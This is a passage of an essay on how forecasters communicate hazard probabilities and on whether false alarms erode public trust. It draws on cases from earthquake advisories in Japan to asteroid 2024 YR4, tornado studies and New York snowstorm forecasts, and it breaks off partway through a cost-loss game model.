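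The agency issued a second northern advisory on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, and asked people in 182 municipalities to be ready to leave immediately. It lifted the advisory a week later, according to Jiji Press's *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). Rikuzentakata, a city that the 2011 tsunami devastated, then polled 1,000 residents. Of the 472 who replied, 90 percent thought the advisory was necessary, but 31 percent had done nothing, according to the local newspaper Tohkai Shimpo's *Awareness Rises to 58 Percent* (2026, in Japanese). The city's disaster chief expected people to get used to advisories that no disaster followed, and was watching whether they would make a habit of checking their supplies or of ignoring the message.

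The agency uses a fixed rule to decide whether to issue these advisories. On 25 June 2026 an earthquake off Iwate produced shaking of the second-highest grade on the Japanese scale, but its moment magnitude, a measure of the slip on the fault, was 6.8, below the threshold of 7.0. Within three hours the agency announced that the earthquake did not qualify for an advisory. The rule means officials don't have to argue about the decision under pressure, but it treats magnitudes 6.9 and 7.0 differently even though the underlying risk does not change abruptly between them.

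The same agency issued an erroneous alert on 16 October 2026, when its system misplaced an earthquake, overestimated its magnitude as 9.9 and warned of severe shaking. The agency cancelled the warning within minutes and apologised, as People's Daily Online reported in *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The agency had given the odds correctly in its August 2024 advisory, so a similar apology for that advisory would have wrongly suggested that it was also a mistake.

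### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile first detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was perhaps 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, and one of its possible paths hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025 the estimated probability of impact had passed 1 percent. On 18 February NASA put it at 3.1 percent, the highest it had ever recorded for an object that size or larger, and the European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 percent. By 24 February NASA's estimate had fallen to 0.004 percent.

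When an asteroid attracts attention, its estimated impact probability usually rises and then collapses. A few weeks of observations determine the orbit only roughly, so the asteroid's possible positions on the date of the possible impact form a long, thin line through space, and Earth covers a tiny part of it. New observations shorten the line. While Earth is still on it, Earth covers a larger share, and the probability rises. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost zero.

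The arithmetic is simple if the possible positions follow a bell curve. Let σ be its standard deviation, d the distance from its centre to Earth and R Earth's radius. The probability of impact is roughly

p = 2R / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Suppose the asteroid will really miss by 40 Earth radii and the curve stays centred on its true path. Better measurements then change the probability like this:

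| Standard deviation, in Earth radii | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 percent |
| 100 | 0.7 percent |
| 40 | 1.2 percent |
| 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 10 | 0.003 percent |

Nothing about the asteroid changes from one row to the next. In practice, the centre of the curve also shifts as observations come in, and the peak can be higher if the centre drifts towards Earth for a while.

This is consistent with a best estimate having no predictable direction of change, because the impact probability of a few asteroids would keep rising to 100 percent. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids at 3 percent will drop to zero and about three will hit, so the average stays at 3 percent. Most asteroids' probabilities also don't rise before they fall, since one that starts at 0.2 percent has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 2 percent. The others drop early, and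 few people outside astronomy hear of them.

While the asteroid's impact probability was still rising, NASA and ESA both said that further observations would probably bring it to zero. ESA explained in January that such figures often rise before they drop. The asteroid was rated level 3 on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to grade impact risks from 0 to 10. The definition of that level also includes a statement that new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

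The agencies also separated the calculation from any decision to act. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued the notice, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group was responsible for advising governments on deflection. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so nobody outside those groups had to do anything, and it was much easier to stay calm than it was at a Japanese beach resort in August.

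### Expiry dates, odds and orders

| Case | Stated chance of the severe outcome | How the null outcome appeared | When the notice ended | Who decided on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage, 2018 | 3 percent in a week for an earthquake above magnitude 7 | Left to subtraction | No end, only falling numbers | Emergency managers |
| Mount Spurr, 2025 | In words, from "equally likely" to "likely, but not certain" | As a named scenario | When the signs had faded | The city, pilots and airlines |
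| Nankai Trough, 2024 | About one in several hundred within a week | Plainly stated by at least one governor | After a week fixed in advance | National government, then each municipality and firm |
| 2024 YR4, 2025 | Up to 3.1 percent | As the expected result | When observations excluded the impact | Governments, with expert advice |

A fixed expiry date suits a danger that fades in a roughly predictable way, as it does after a large earthquake. Officials can end the advisory without seeming to admit an error, and hotels and railways have a date to plan for. The one-week length is partly a convention, since the eighth day is hardly safer than the seventh. Volcanic danger has no such predictable decline, so an expiry date for Spurr in March would have been a guess. The observatory instead named the evidence that would lower the odds of an eruption, and closed the episode when that evidence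 had accumulated.

Japan gave the most useful probability of the four for everyday decisions, but many people never absorbed it, probably in part because the official message led with "higher than usual" and the advice to prepare. "Several times higher" and "one in several hundred" describe the same odds, but the second is far less alarming. Giving both would help, as would adding that all but about one in several hundred such cases end without a great earthquake.

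Separating scientific advice from orders let the Alaskan scientists raise and lower their estimate without closing anything, and it left decisions to people who knew the downsides. The drawback was clear in Japan, where the national government asked for both readiness and normal life. Municipalities had to work out what that meant for a beach or a festival, and many said they had hesitated. Scientists can leave decisions to other people only if those people have already decided what they will do at each level.

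### The reasonable worst case

For each hazard in the National Risk Register, the British government describes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version that is still plausible after highly unlikely variations are excluded. Hospitals, councils and power companies then plan for it. In the snowy city, they would plan for 20 inches rather than the average.

The register gives a likelihood band for each scenario, but people often repeat the number of casualties without it. In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the government's planning assumptions included up to 65,000 deaths in Britain. Officials explained that this was a planning figure, but newspapers still reported that 65,000 people could die. The government cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. About 460 people died. Anyone who had taken the first figure as a forecast would have thought it more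 than a hundred times too high, although planners intend a worst case to be higher than the actual outcome.

The term "reasonable worst case" can be mistaken for a prediction. "Reasonable" is meant to limit how bad the scenario may be, but a listener may take it to mean that the scenario is reasonable to expect. People can also dispute whether a scenario is a worst case at all. In August 2019 the Sunday Times published a leaked government paper, Operation Yellowhammer, on shortages and delays if Britain left the European Union without a deal. Ministers called it a worst case, while the journalist who obtained it said that her copy described the same events as the "base scenario". The two labels imply very different probabilities, and readers could not tell from the text of the scenario which was right.

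A planner who needs only one scenario can safely use the worst case, because the plan is meant to prepare for it. The public also needs the rest of the forecast. The observatory's February list for Spurr provided that better than the British figures of 2009, because it put the damaging eruption beside the failed one and compared the two.

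## Do people stop listening after a warning comes to nothing?

A warning that comes to nothing is evidence about the forecaster, but a single case can be weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a hurricane a 40 percent chance of landfall, another gives it 5 percent, and the storm stays at sea. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.60 and the second gave it 0.95, so the outcome favours the second forecaster by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. If the same thing happens with five independent storms, the ratio grows to 1.58⁵, or about 10 to 1.

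Imagine a listener who at first finds both forecasters equally believable, and who hears the same two forecasts before every storm:

| Null outcomes so far | Odds in favour of the 5 percent forecaster | Listener's own probability of landfall next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 22.5 percent |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 19 percent |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 12 percent |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 8 percent |

If this listener's cost-loss ratio is 0.10, she should protect herself before each of the first four storms but not before the fifth. Responding less after several false alarms can therefore be reasonable. But one landfall would favour the 40 percent forecaster by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1, which would nearly cancel the evidence from the five null outcomes. Even a sound 40 percent forecaster will have five null outcomes in a row about 8 percent of the time. Each storm should be counted only once, since a week of daily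 warnings about one hurricane ends in a single outcome.

The rarer the severe outcome, the less people can learn from a warning that comes to nothing. If a great earthquake follows about one Nankai Trough advisory in 300, each quiet week after an advisory shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.003 towards the sceptic's view that such an earthquake is impossible. It would take about 690 quiet advisories to shift the odds by a factor of 10, and hardly anyone will wait that long before forming an opinion of the system.

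People can reason this way only if they noticed the probability. Someone who heard "40 percent" as "a hurricane is coming" will conclude that the forecaster was wrong if no hurricane comes. Ardid and colleagues argue that people stop complying fastest when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust or protective action after false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule alone, a cheap precaution against a deadly flood is worth taking even when the flood is very unlikely, so agencies should probably warn more often than they do. According to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings that draws on earlier work by Roulston and Smith, the thresholds agencies use make sense only if false alarms reduce later response. Yet the paper describes the existence of that effect as "still debatable".

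### What people count as a false alarm

Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records the outcome of each. Its false alarm ratio is the share of warnings for which no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. The national ratio was 74 percent in the five years before the study by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015).

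The Weather Service doesn't publicise that figure, and nobody tells residents afterwards that a warning was a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked them what a false alarm is. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7 percent described a siren test or a faulty system. So when a forecaster admits to a "false alarm", a large minority of people may think she had no good reason to issue the warning.

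Respondents also rated how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). About 65 percent chose 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false alarms. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict the rating, but people who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms.

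In the simple correlations, people who thought of false alarms as unjustified reported more of them. The regression seemed to show the opposite, which the researchers found counterintuitive, but the reversal may come from how they coded the answers. The regression table lists other yes-or-no factors by their "no" answer, such as having no children, and if it does the same here, the two results agree.

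### Experiments with controlled records

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that varied the rate of false alarms in the advice each group received. Participants decided over a series of nights whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid. They received a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing.

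A very high false alarm rate led to worse decisions, consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but so did a very low one. Advice that almost never raises a false alarm tends to miss some of the nights when roads freeze. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included a probability, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, that separated false alarms from misses. In each of ten imaginary seasons, a participant had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme. A forecast gave the probability of an extreme season and added a warning if that probability was 60 percent or higher. Participants then stated the most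 they would pay for full protection.

For nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities, a second received many false alarms and a third received many misses. In the tenth season all three groups received accurate forecasts, so any difference in what the groups paid came from their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Share of warnings that came true | Average offer after a warning in season ten | Average offer without a warning |
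|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | About 75 percent | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | About 42 percent | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | Under 20 percent | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarms reduced offers after a warning by 25 points, a small cry-wolf effect (0.2 standard deviations). A participant who cared only about average winnings and judged the warnings only by how often they had come true would have offered about 210 points. Participants offered 305, so they evidently gave the stated probability much more weight than the record. This was the right choice because the tenth forecast was accurate, though they couldn't have known that.

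The third group had the worst false alarm ratio of the three because it received very few warnings and most of them came to nothing. Yet its members offered the most, probably because they had seen so many extreme seasons arrive without a warning. The false alarm ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond, since misses can make them more cautious. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also point out that both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability.

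### Tornado deaths and sheltering

The strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from tornado casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

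They also found that false alarms and the lead time of warnings had effects of about the same size. They infer that the Weather Service could not have saved lives by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. But casualty records do not show what people did. Someone who died may have ignored the warning, never heard it, or sheltered in a building that collapsed.

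Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done, and those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18 percent. If 70 percent of residents acted in one county, about 66 percent would act in a county with a ratio ten points higher. The same difference lowers the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

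These figures are less certain than they look. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so 17 events can supply at most 17 different values, and a standard regression on 804 answers will overstate the precision. Only 11 percent of the people selected completed the survey, and those who did were older and more often female than their neighbours. Only two of the 17 events were false alarms, so most respondents had just been through a storm that produced a tornado. However, unlike most other studies, this one used interviews held within a month of each event about what people had actually done.

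The actual false alarm ratio predicted people's behaviour, but their own impression of it did not. This is puzzling, because if remembering false alarms made people ignore warnings, those who thought false alarms were common should have been the least likely to act. People may pick up a habit of ignoring sirens from neighbours without ever estimating how often the sirens are wrong. Or false alarms may have had no effect, and something else about those counties reduced sheltering.

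*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a more conventional chain of causes in a large regional survey. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado warning. When the researchers compared the answers with the official archive of warnings, they found that people's impressions of accuracy partly matched the real record. Trainor and colleagues also saw a faint link between the two in their raw data (a correlation of 0.075), but it disappeared when they allowed for other factors. The two studies therefore disagree less about perception than their main findings suggest. Ripberger's survey measured only what people said they would do, which is often more than they actually do.

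### Repeated hurricane evacuations

Evacuating is a much greater burden on a family than spending a few minutes in a sheltered room, so false alarms might do more harm before hurricanes. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the whole coast, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), a talk about research with Susan Cutter, describes interviews, begun less than two weeks after Fran, with 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach.

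Overall, 42 percent left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, and 76 percent made the same choice both times. If those figures cover the same people, about 21 percent left only for Fran, and about 3 percent left for Bertha but stayed for Fran. But Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left for it if Bertha had not come first.

Dow's team also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21 percent said no and 48 percent said it depended. Of those who said no, a few complained that the government had cried wolf, but most thought their homes were safe, and 81 percent had stayed for both storms. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor part in people's decisions, but warned that a group resistant to evacuation might be forming. Dow put this group at almost a third of residents, more than the 21 percent who said no.

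The survey results were worse for trust in officials than for evacuation. Between 15 and 18 percent of people named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, compared with 6 to 8 percent for the governor's office. Among those whose decision would depend on the storm, fewer than 2 percent said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials. Dow took this as a significant loss of credibility, but the team had no figures from before Bertha, so officials' credibility may already have been low.

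By 2019 some officials in the Southeast worried about evacuation fatigue. Hurricane Dorian was the fourth storm in four years that some residents had to flee (Claims Journal, *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue*, 2019). On the evening it reached the Myrtle Beach area, the county's emergency coordinator estimated that 15 to 40 percent of residents had left the evacuation zones, according to the South Carolina broadcaster SCETV. This estimate is well below Fran's 60 percent, but forecasters expected Dorian's centre to stay offshore. Residents who stayed may have been tired of evacuating, or they may have been following the forecast.

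### Near misses

After a warning comes to nothing, people may trust the forecaster as much as before but prepare less next time because they see the hazard as less dangerous. Psychologists who study this call an event a near miss if it had a real chance of ending in disaster but luck prevented it. South Carolina had a near miss when Imelda turned out to sea.

In two studies reported in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) told some participants about earlier near misses. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who were not told. In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane, and the near-miss information had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*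 reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters reacted in the same way as the public, and that some people who had escaped a flood bought no insurance at all.

How the earlier event is described can reverse the effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, suggests that near misses change how bad people expect the consequences to be more than how likely they think the event is. If so, emphasizing the probability would do little to counter the effect.

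Whether people draw the wrong lesson from a warning that came to nothing depends on why it came to nothing. Owners learn something about their house if it stands after a hurricane passes over it, but not if the hurricane turns away 200 miles offshore. When a track forecast is split, a warning usually comes to nothing because the storm turned away, and that is when people should infer least about their own safety.

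Those experiments used imagined situations. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) covers a real near miss. The researchers interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida over five days while Dorian, at times a Category 5 hurricane, threatened the state. They questioned 255 of the same households again several months after the storm had missed Florida. The average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant change. Residents' concern about the consequences and their estimates of the probability of a flood and the cost of damage did not change significantly.

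That result only weakly supports a near-miss effect. People worry more while a hurricane is approaching than on an ordinary day months later, and de Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group that Dorian had never threatened. They also measured feelings and beliefs, not whether anybody later evacuated or bought insurance. The small change does suggest that one near miss has little effect on most beliefs about flood risk.

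### Tired, or no longer convinced?

Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*, notes many reports that people comply less after repeated evacuations from wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides. This "fatigue" could be exhaustion, which may leave people unable to face another evacuation soon. It could also be the cry-wolf effect, in which each false alarm lowers people's estimate of the danger until leaving no longer seems worth the trouble. A quiet year should relieve exhaustion, but it would not give people any new reason to believe the next warning.

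People can also become less afraid without growing exhausted or distrustful. Harvey discusses 13 surveys taken in Hong Kong during the 2009 influenza pandemic. As the months passed, people kept less distance from one another, possibly because they had become less worried about infection. British officials justified delaying a lockdown in March 2020 partly by predicting that people would tire of it, but Harvey found too little evidence of such fatigue to support the delay.

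The war in Ukraine has since provided much better data on repeated alerts. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study of how people moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts, based on anonymous location records from 17 million mobile devices, covering 60 percent of the country's connected population. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened over time and was weakest when they had been living under a long state of emergency.

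*Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* considers whether people had learned which alerts to ignore or had found better ways to shelter, and concludes that neither could explain the decline. That points to fatigue rather than a cry-wolf effect. The paper estimates that responding to alerts avoided 35 to 45 percent of civilian casualties, and that sustained responsiveness could have avoided a further 8 to 15 percent of casualties in later periods of the war. Few hazard agencies will ever issue thousands of alerts to the same people, so the size of this decline is a poor guide to how people would respond to an evacuation order every few years.

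### Why the results conflict

Hembach-Stunden and colleagues reviewed studies of the cry-wolf effect and found conflicting results. Several studies, including the work on tornado deaths, find that people protect themselves less after false alarms. Dow and Cutter's hurricane study and a 2010 study of tornado warnings find no clear effect, and Trainor's survey and a 2019 study by Lim and colleagues give mixed results. Some of these results may be compatible, because a study can miss a small effect. In the British experiment, false alarms reduced offers after a warning by about 8 percent. If Bertha had reduced evacuation for Fran by the same proportion, from 65 to 60 percent, Dow's team could hardly have detected it with 271 interviews and two storms of different strength.

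Confounding is a more serious problem. Suppose one region mostly has weak tornadoes, which are harder to identify on radar and less likely to kill. Forecasters there will raise more false alarms, and residents may sensibly shelter less often. A comparison of regions would then show less sheltering where false alarms are common, even if past false alarms had no effect on residents. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but attitudes to risk also vary between regions and are difficult to measure. To avoid this problem, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants could not choose which forecasts they received.

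But the experiment leaves out much of what makes real warnings hard to judge. Its participants learned the result after every season, and ten seasons took about ten minutes. A family that hears a tornado warning may never find out whether a tornado touched down, and may have forgotten the last warning by the time the next one comes. The experiment is evidence that false alarms can change behaviour, but it can't show how much they do so over years of ordinary life.

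The number of warnings matters as well. People in parts of Oklahoma may hear tornado warnings several times a year, enough to form a habit, while a coastal town may receive a hurricane evacuation order once in several years. The calculation with two forecasters gives the same reason to expect a difference, because a single null outcome should change a listener's mind only a little. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, similarly distinguishes one false alarm from many, and reports that one usually does not reduce later response if people understand why it happened. (The note uses "near miss" for a dangerous event that came without a warning and did no harm, which is not the meaning that Dillon and Tinsley use.)

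People may act on a warning even when they have little trust in officials. In South Carolina, residents gave officials low marks for reliability but evacuated in greater numbers for the second storm, partly because they had other sources of information. The response to a sound forecast can also become a political issue. In June 2026, officials in Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency over a forecast of powerful waves, and hundreds of people evacuated. One buoy recorded a wave of about 10 metres, but damage on shore was limited, and commentators asked whether the warning had been an overreaction.

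Two months earlier, a New Zealand mayor had refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency for a former tropical cyclone, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick call the problem "institutional trust fatigue" and distinguish it from tiredness with warnings. The distinction is plausible, but they offer these episodes as examples and did not measure how anyone responded to a later warning. If they are right, fewer false alarms would help only a little, because people who distrust the government would find fault with the next warning anyway.

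### When the alert itself is a mistake

The cases so far mostly concern warnings that were reasonable when officials issued them. An erroneous alert gives people a better reason for doubt because it reveals a fault in the system, whereas a 40 percent forecast may have been sound even if nothing happens. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the system's first public alert, so recipients had no earlier successful warnings to weigh against the error.

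For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon after an alert that had reached only part of the country, so they could compare people who received it with people who did not. Most respondents were still motivated to follow earthquake alerts and still wanted them, even for earthquakes they would feel but that would do no damage. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, which they had received almost daily for a year, so the number of false alarms alone does not determine how much people will tolerate. The survey measured attitudes after one error, in a country at war, and the researchers could not observe what people would do in a second alert.

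On 29 November 2026, tsunami sirens sounded by mistake along the coast of Washington State, telling people to move to higher ground immediately. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands at about 7 p.m., and the National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for that area but not for Washington. Staff at the state's Emergency Management Division saw the warning and activated the sirens before they fully understood it, as the division admitted in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026).

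Residents of Ilwaco did so, and council member Matt Lessnau heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. He said the mistake had put lives at risk and feared that people would not trust the sirens in a real emergency. The division promised to review its decisions. Nobody has measured whether trust fell, but the Israeli survey gives some reason to hope that one error will not ruin it.

Staff probably had time to check. According to a recent state analysis, even a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is closer than the Aleutians, would give several coastal towns in Washington more than three hours before the first waves arrived. Residents who check the news before leaving next time would lose little if the tsunami came from Alaska. An earthquake just off Washington's coast would give them far less time.

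## How can forecasters keep their credibility before and after a null outcome?

Washington's emergency managers could apologise for the tsunami sirens because their staff had made a mistake. A forecaster who gives a storm a 40 percent chance may have made no mistake when it misses, but she can still expect blame. This gives her a reason to shade the forecast, which means publishing something other than her best estimate to protect her reputation or make people act. She might raise the figure so that nobody can accuse her of failing to warn them. She might also hold it steady so that she doesn't seem to change her mind, as the Hurricane Center partly did with its middle track for Joaquin. Forecasters for New York City faced both temptations in two snowstorms.

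### New York, January 2015

On 26 January 2015 the National Weather Service predicted 20 to 30 inches of snow for New York City (Weather Underground, 2015). Officials closed the city's roads and public transport before the heavy snow began. Central Park got 9.8 inches (Weather Gamut, 2015, *First Major Winter Storm of 2015 in NYC*). The storm had passed 75 to 100 miles east of its predicted track and dropped more than two feet on parts of Long Island and Massachusetts (Borenstein and Mulvihill, 2015, *Where did the snow go?*).

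The European ensemble reflected much of this doubt. In its later forecasts, the chance of at least a foot of snow in New York had fallen to 40 percent, while the chance of exceptional snow in Boston kept rising. But ECMWF reports that its single high-resolution run on Sunday had given both cities the equivalent of about 20 inches. A 40 percent chance could still have justified closing the city, but the forecast of 20 to 30 inches did not show officials that a much smaller snowfall was at least as likely.

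Gary Szatkowski, who headed the Weather Service's office in Mount Holly, New Jersey, offered his "deepest apologies" to officials and the public on Twitter. His office covered New Jersey and Philadelphia, but not New York City. CBS News' *Blizzard 2015* (2015) reports that he received a lot of support on social media. Louis Uccellini, the director of the Weather Service, played down the apology. He called the forecast the right decision and said he would rather warn too much than too little, but added that the agency had to communicate uncertainty better.

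Szatkowski was right to apologise, but his mistake was leaving out the odds. Uccellini's preference for too much warning makes sense for a city that would lose far more from a blizzard than from a closure, but it belongs in the city's decision rather than in the forecast. If a forecaster raises a 20 percent chance to 40 percent to be safe, and a mayor then closes the city at anything above 25 percent to be safe, they have counted the same caution twice.

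Politicians have reasons to be cautious. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said critics had accused him of under-reacting to a storm in Buffalo two months earlier. New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, defended his travel ban by saying that at 9 p.m. on Monday forecasters were still telling him to expect 20 inches of snow. His defence is fair, and it shifts responsibility for the ban to the forecast.

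### New York, March 2017

Two years later the Weather Service predicted 18 to 24 inches of snow for New York City. On the Monday afternoon before the storm, its meteorologists in Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington held a conference call about new model runs that predicted far less. They kept the high forecast "out of extreme caution", said Greg Carbin, chief of forecast operations at the Weather Prediction Center (Associated Press, *Weather Service decided last minute not to cut snow forecast*). By late Tuesday afternoon Central Park had a little more than 7 inches. The agency said that a dramatic change to the forecast might have led to "less readiness and vigilance" (quoted in Media Confidential, *NWS Accused Of Knowingly Misleading Public*, 2017).

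The forecasters had the amount of precipitation about right, but the line between rain and snow moved inland, so much of it fell on the city as sleet and rain. Carbin argued that a lower snowfall figure would have led people to think the danger had passed, when ice and sleet were still a threat. That worry is reasonable, but the forecasters could have lowered the snowfall figure and put the ice warning beside it, much as the Hurricane Center had kept its forecast of Joaquin's rain separate from its forecast of the storm's track.

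A blog post hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2017) offers a better defence. It cites an old rule against changing a big forecast because of one or two model runs, since doing so means chasing the model and confusing people. A forecaster who applies the rule honestly is not shading, because one new run is limited evidence and her best estimate should move only part of the way towards it. But the estimate should still move, and the Weather Service's forecasters thought there was a good chance that the big totals would not come.

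The same post points out that the Weather Service had published maps of the low and high ends of its forecast, and that the low-end maps showed almost no snow south of Wilmington. So the information was public, but most people got the high number.

Forecasters may delay updates more often when the news is good. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from western Washington in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds for Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast, and critics then called it a gross exaggeration. A later paper by Burgeno and Joslyn mentions unpublished interviews in which forecasters seemed more reluctant to revise a forecast down than up. If that is common, published figures will be too high on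 average, and there will be more false alarms than if forecasters published their own judgement.

### Is it worse to change a forecast or to be wrong?

The 2017 decision rested on a belief about the public, that a sudden change would do more harm than an error. Burgeno and Joslyn tested a version of this belief in three experiments with psychology students at the University of Washington. After seeing snow forecasts from Monday and Tuesday, each student advised schools whether to close on Wednesday. Students lost 2 points if they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and at least 6 inches of snow fell. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

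Half of the forecast pairs changed between Monday and Tuesday and half did not. Tuesday's forecast was exactly right in half of the main trials and 2 inches out in the others. The average ratings were:

| Experiment | Students analysed | Unchanged and right | Changed and right | Unchanged and wrong | Changed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.10 | 2.96 |
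| 3 | 158 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

Changing the forecast reduced trust, but being wrong reduced it more. The comparison closest to the 2017 choice is between forecasters who changed their forecast and were right and those who kept it and were wrong. Those who changed it earned more trust in all three experiments, though the difference in the third was small enough to be chance. Students saw the same snowfall figures for these two cases in every experiment, so the average advantage of about 0.2 points is probably a better guide than any single result.

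Forecasts that changed and were still wrong received the lowest ratings. In the third experiment, Monday's forecast was right in these cases and Tuesday's was wrong. This gives some support to the rule against changing a forecast because of a single model run.

The second experiment also suggests that lowering a forecast doesn't make everyone relax completely. When Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed the schools 23 percent of the time if the forecast had changed and 9 percent of the time if it had not, apparently because they took the change as a sign of uncertainty. People will still prepare less for 4 inches than for 7.

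These changes were about 2 inches, far less than New York's 2017 forecast would have had to fall. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) tested larger, more realistic changes of up to 8 inches. The study gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. Half of the students also saw the probability of 6 inches or more of snow.

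Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15 percent. Each inch of change lowered those odds by about 7 percent, so this time changing a forecast increased trust slightly. But most of the changes were upward, even after Burgeno and Joslyn reversed 19 pairs to get more downward ones, and the snowfall after an upward change usually exceeded the second forecast. Trust may have risen because the snow confirmed the trend. Neither paper tested a drop from two feet to a few inches, which people would experience differently. The experiments are good evidence that small updates do little harm, but weaker evidence about a split forecast that settles on the null outcome.

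### When can a city believe its forecaster?

Shading a forecast can also fail because the listener recognizes it. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* models this as a cost-loss game in which one player has the forecast, the other must decide whether to pay for protection, and their interests may differ. The decision maker therefore has to consider what the forecaster would gain by exaggerating.

In the snowy city, closing costs $5 million, a storm does $20 million of damage, and the threshold for closing is a 25 percent chance of a storm. Suppose that on threatening nights the true chance is either 15 or 40 percent, and that 15 percent nights are twice as common. The forecaster will take most of the blame for a miss, so she wants the city to close whenever the chance is above 10 percent. If the city believes whatever she reports, she will report 40 percent every night.

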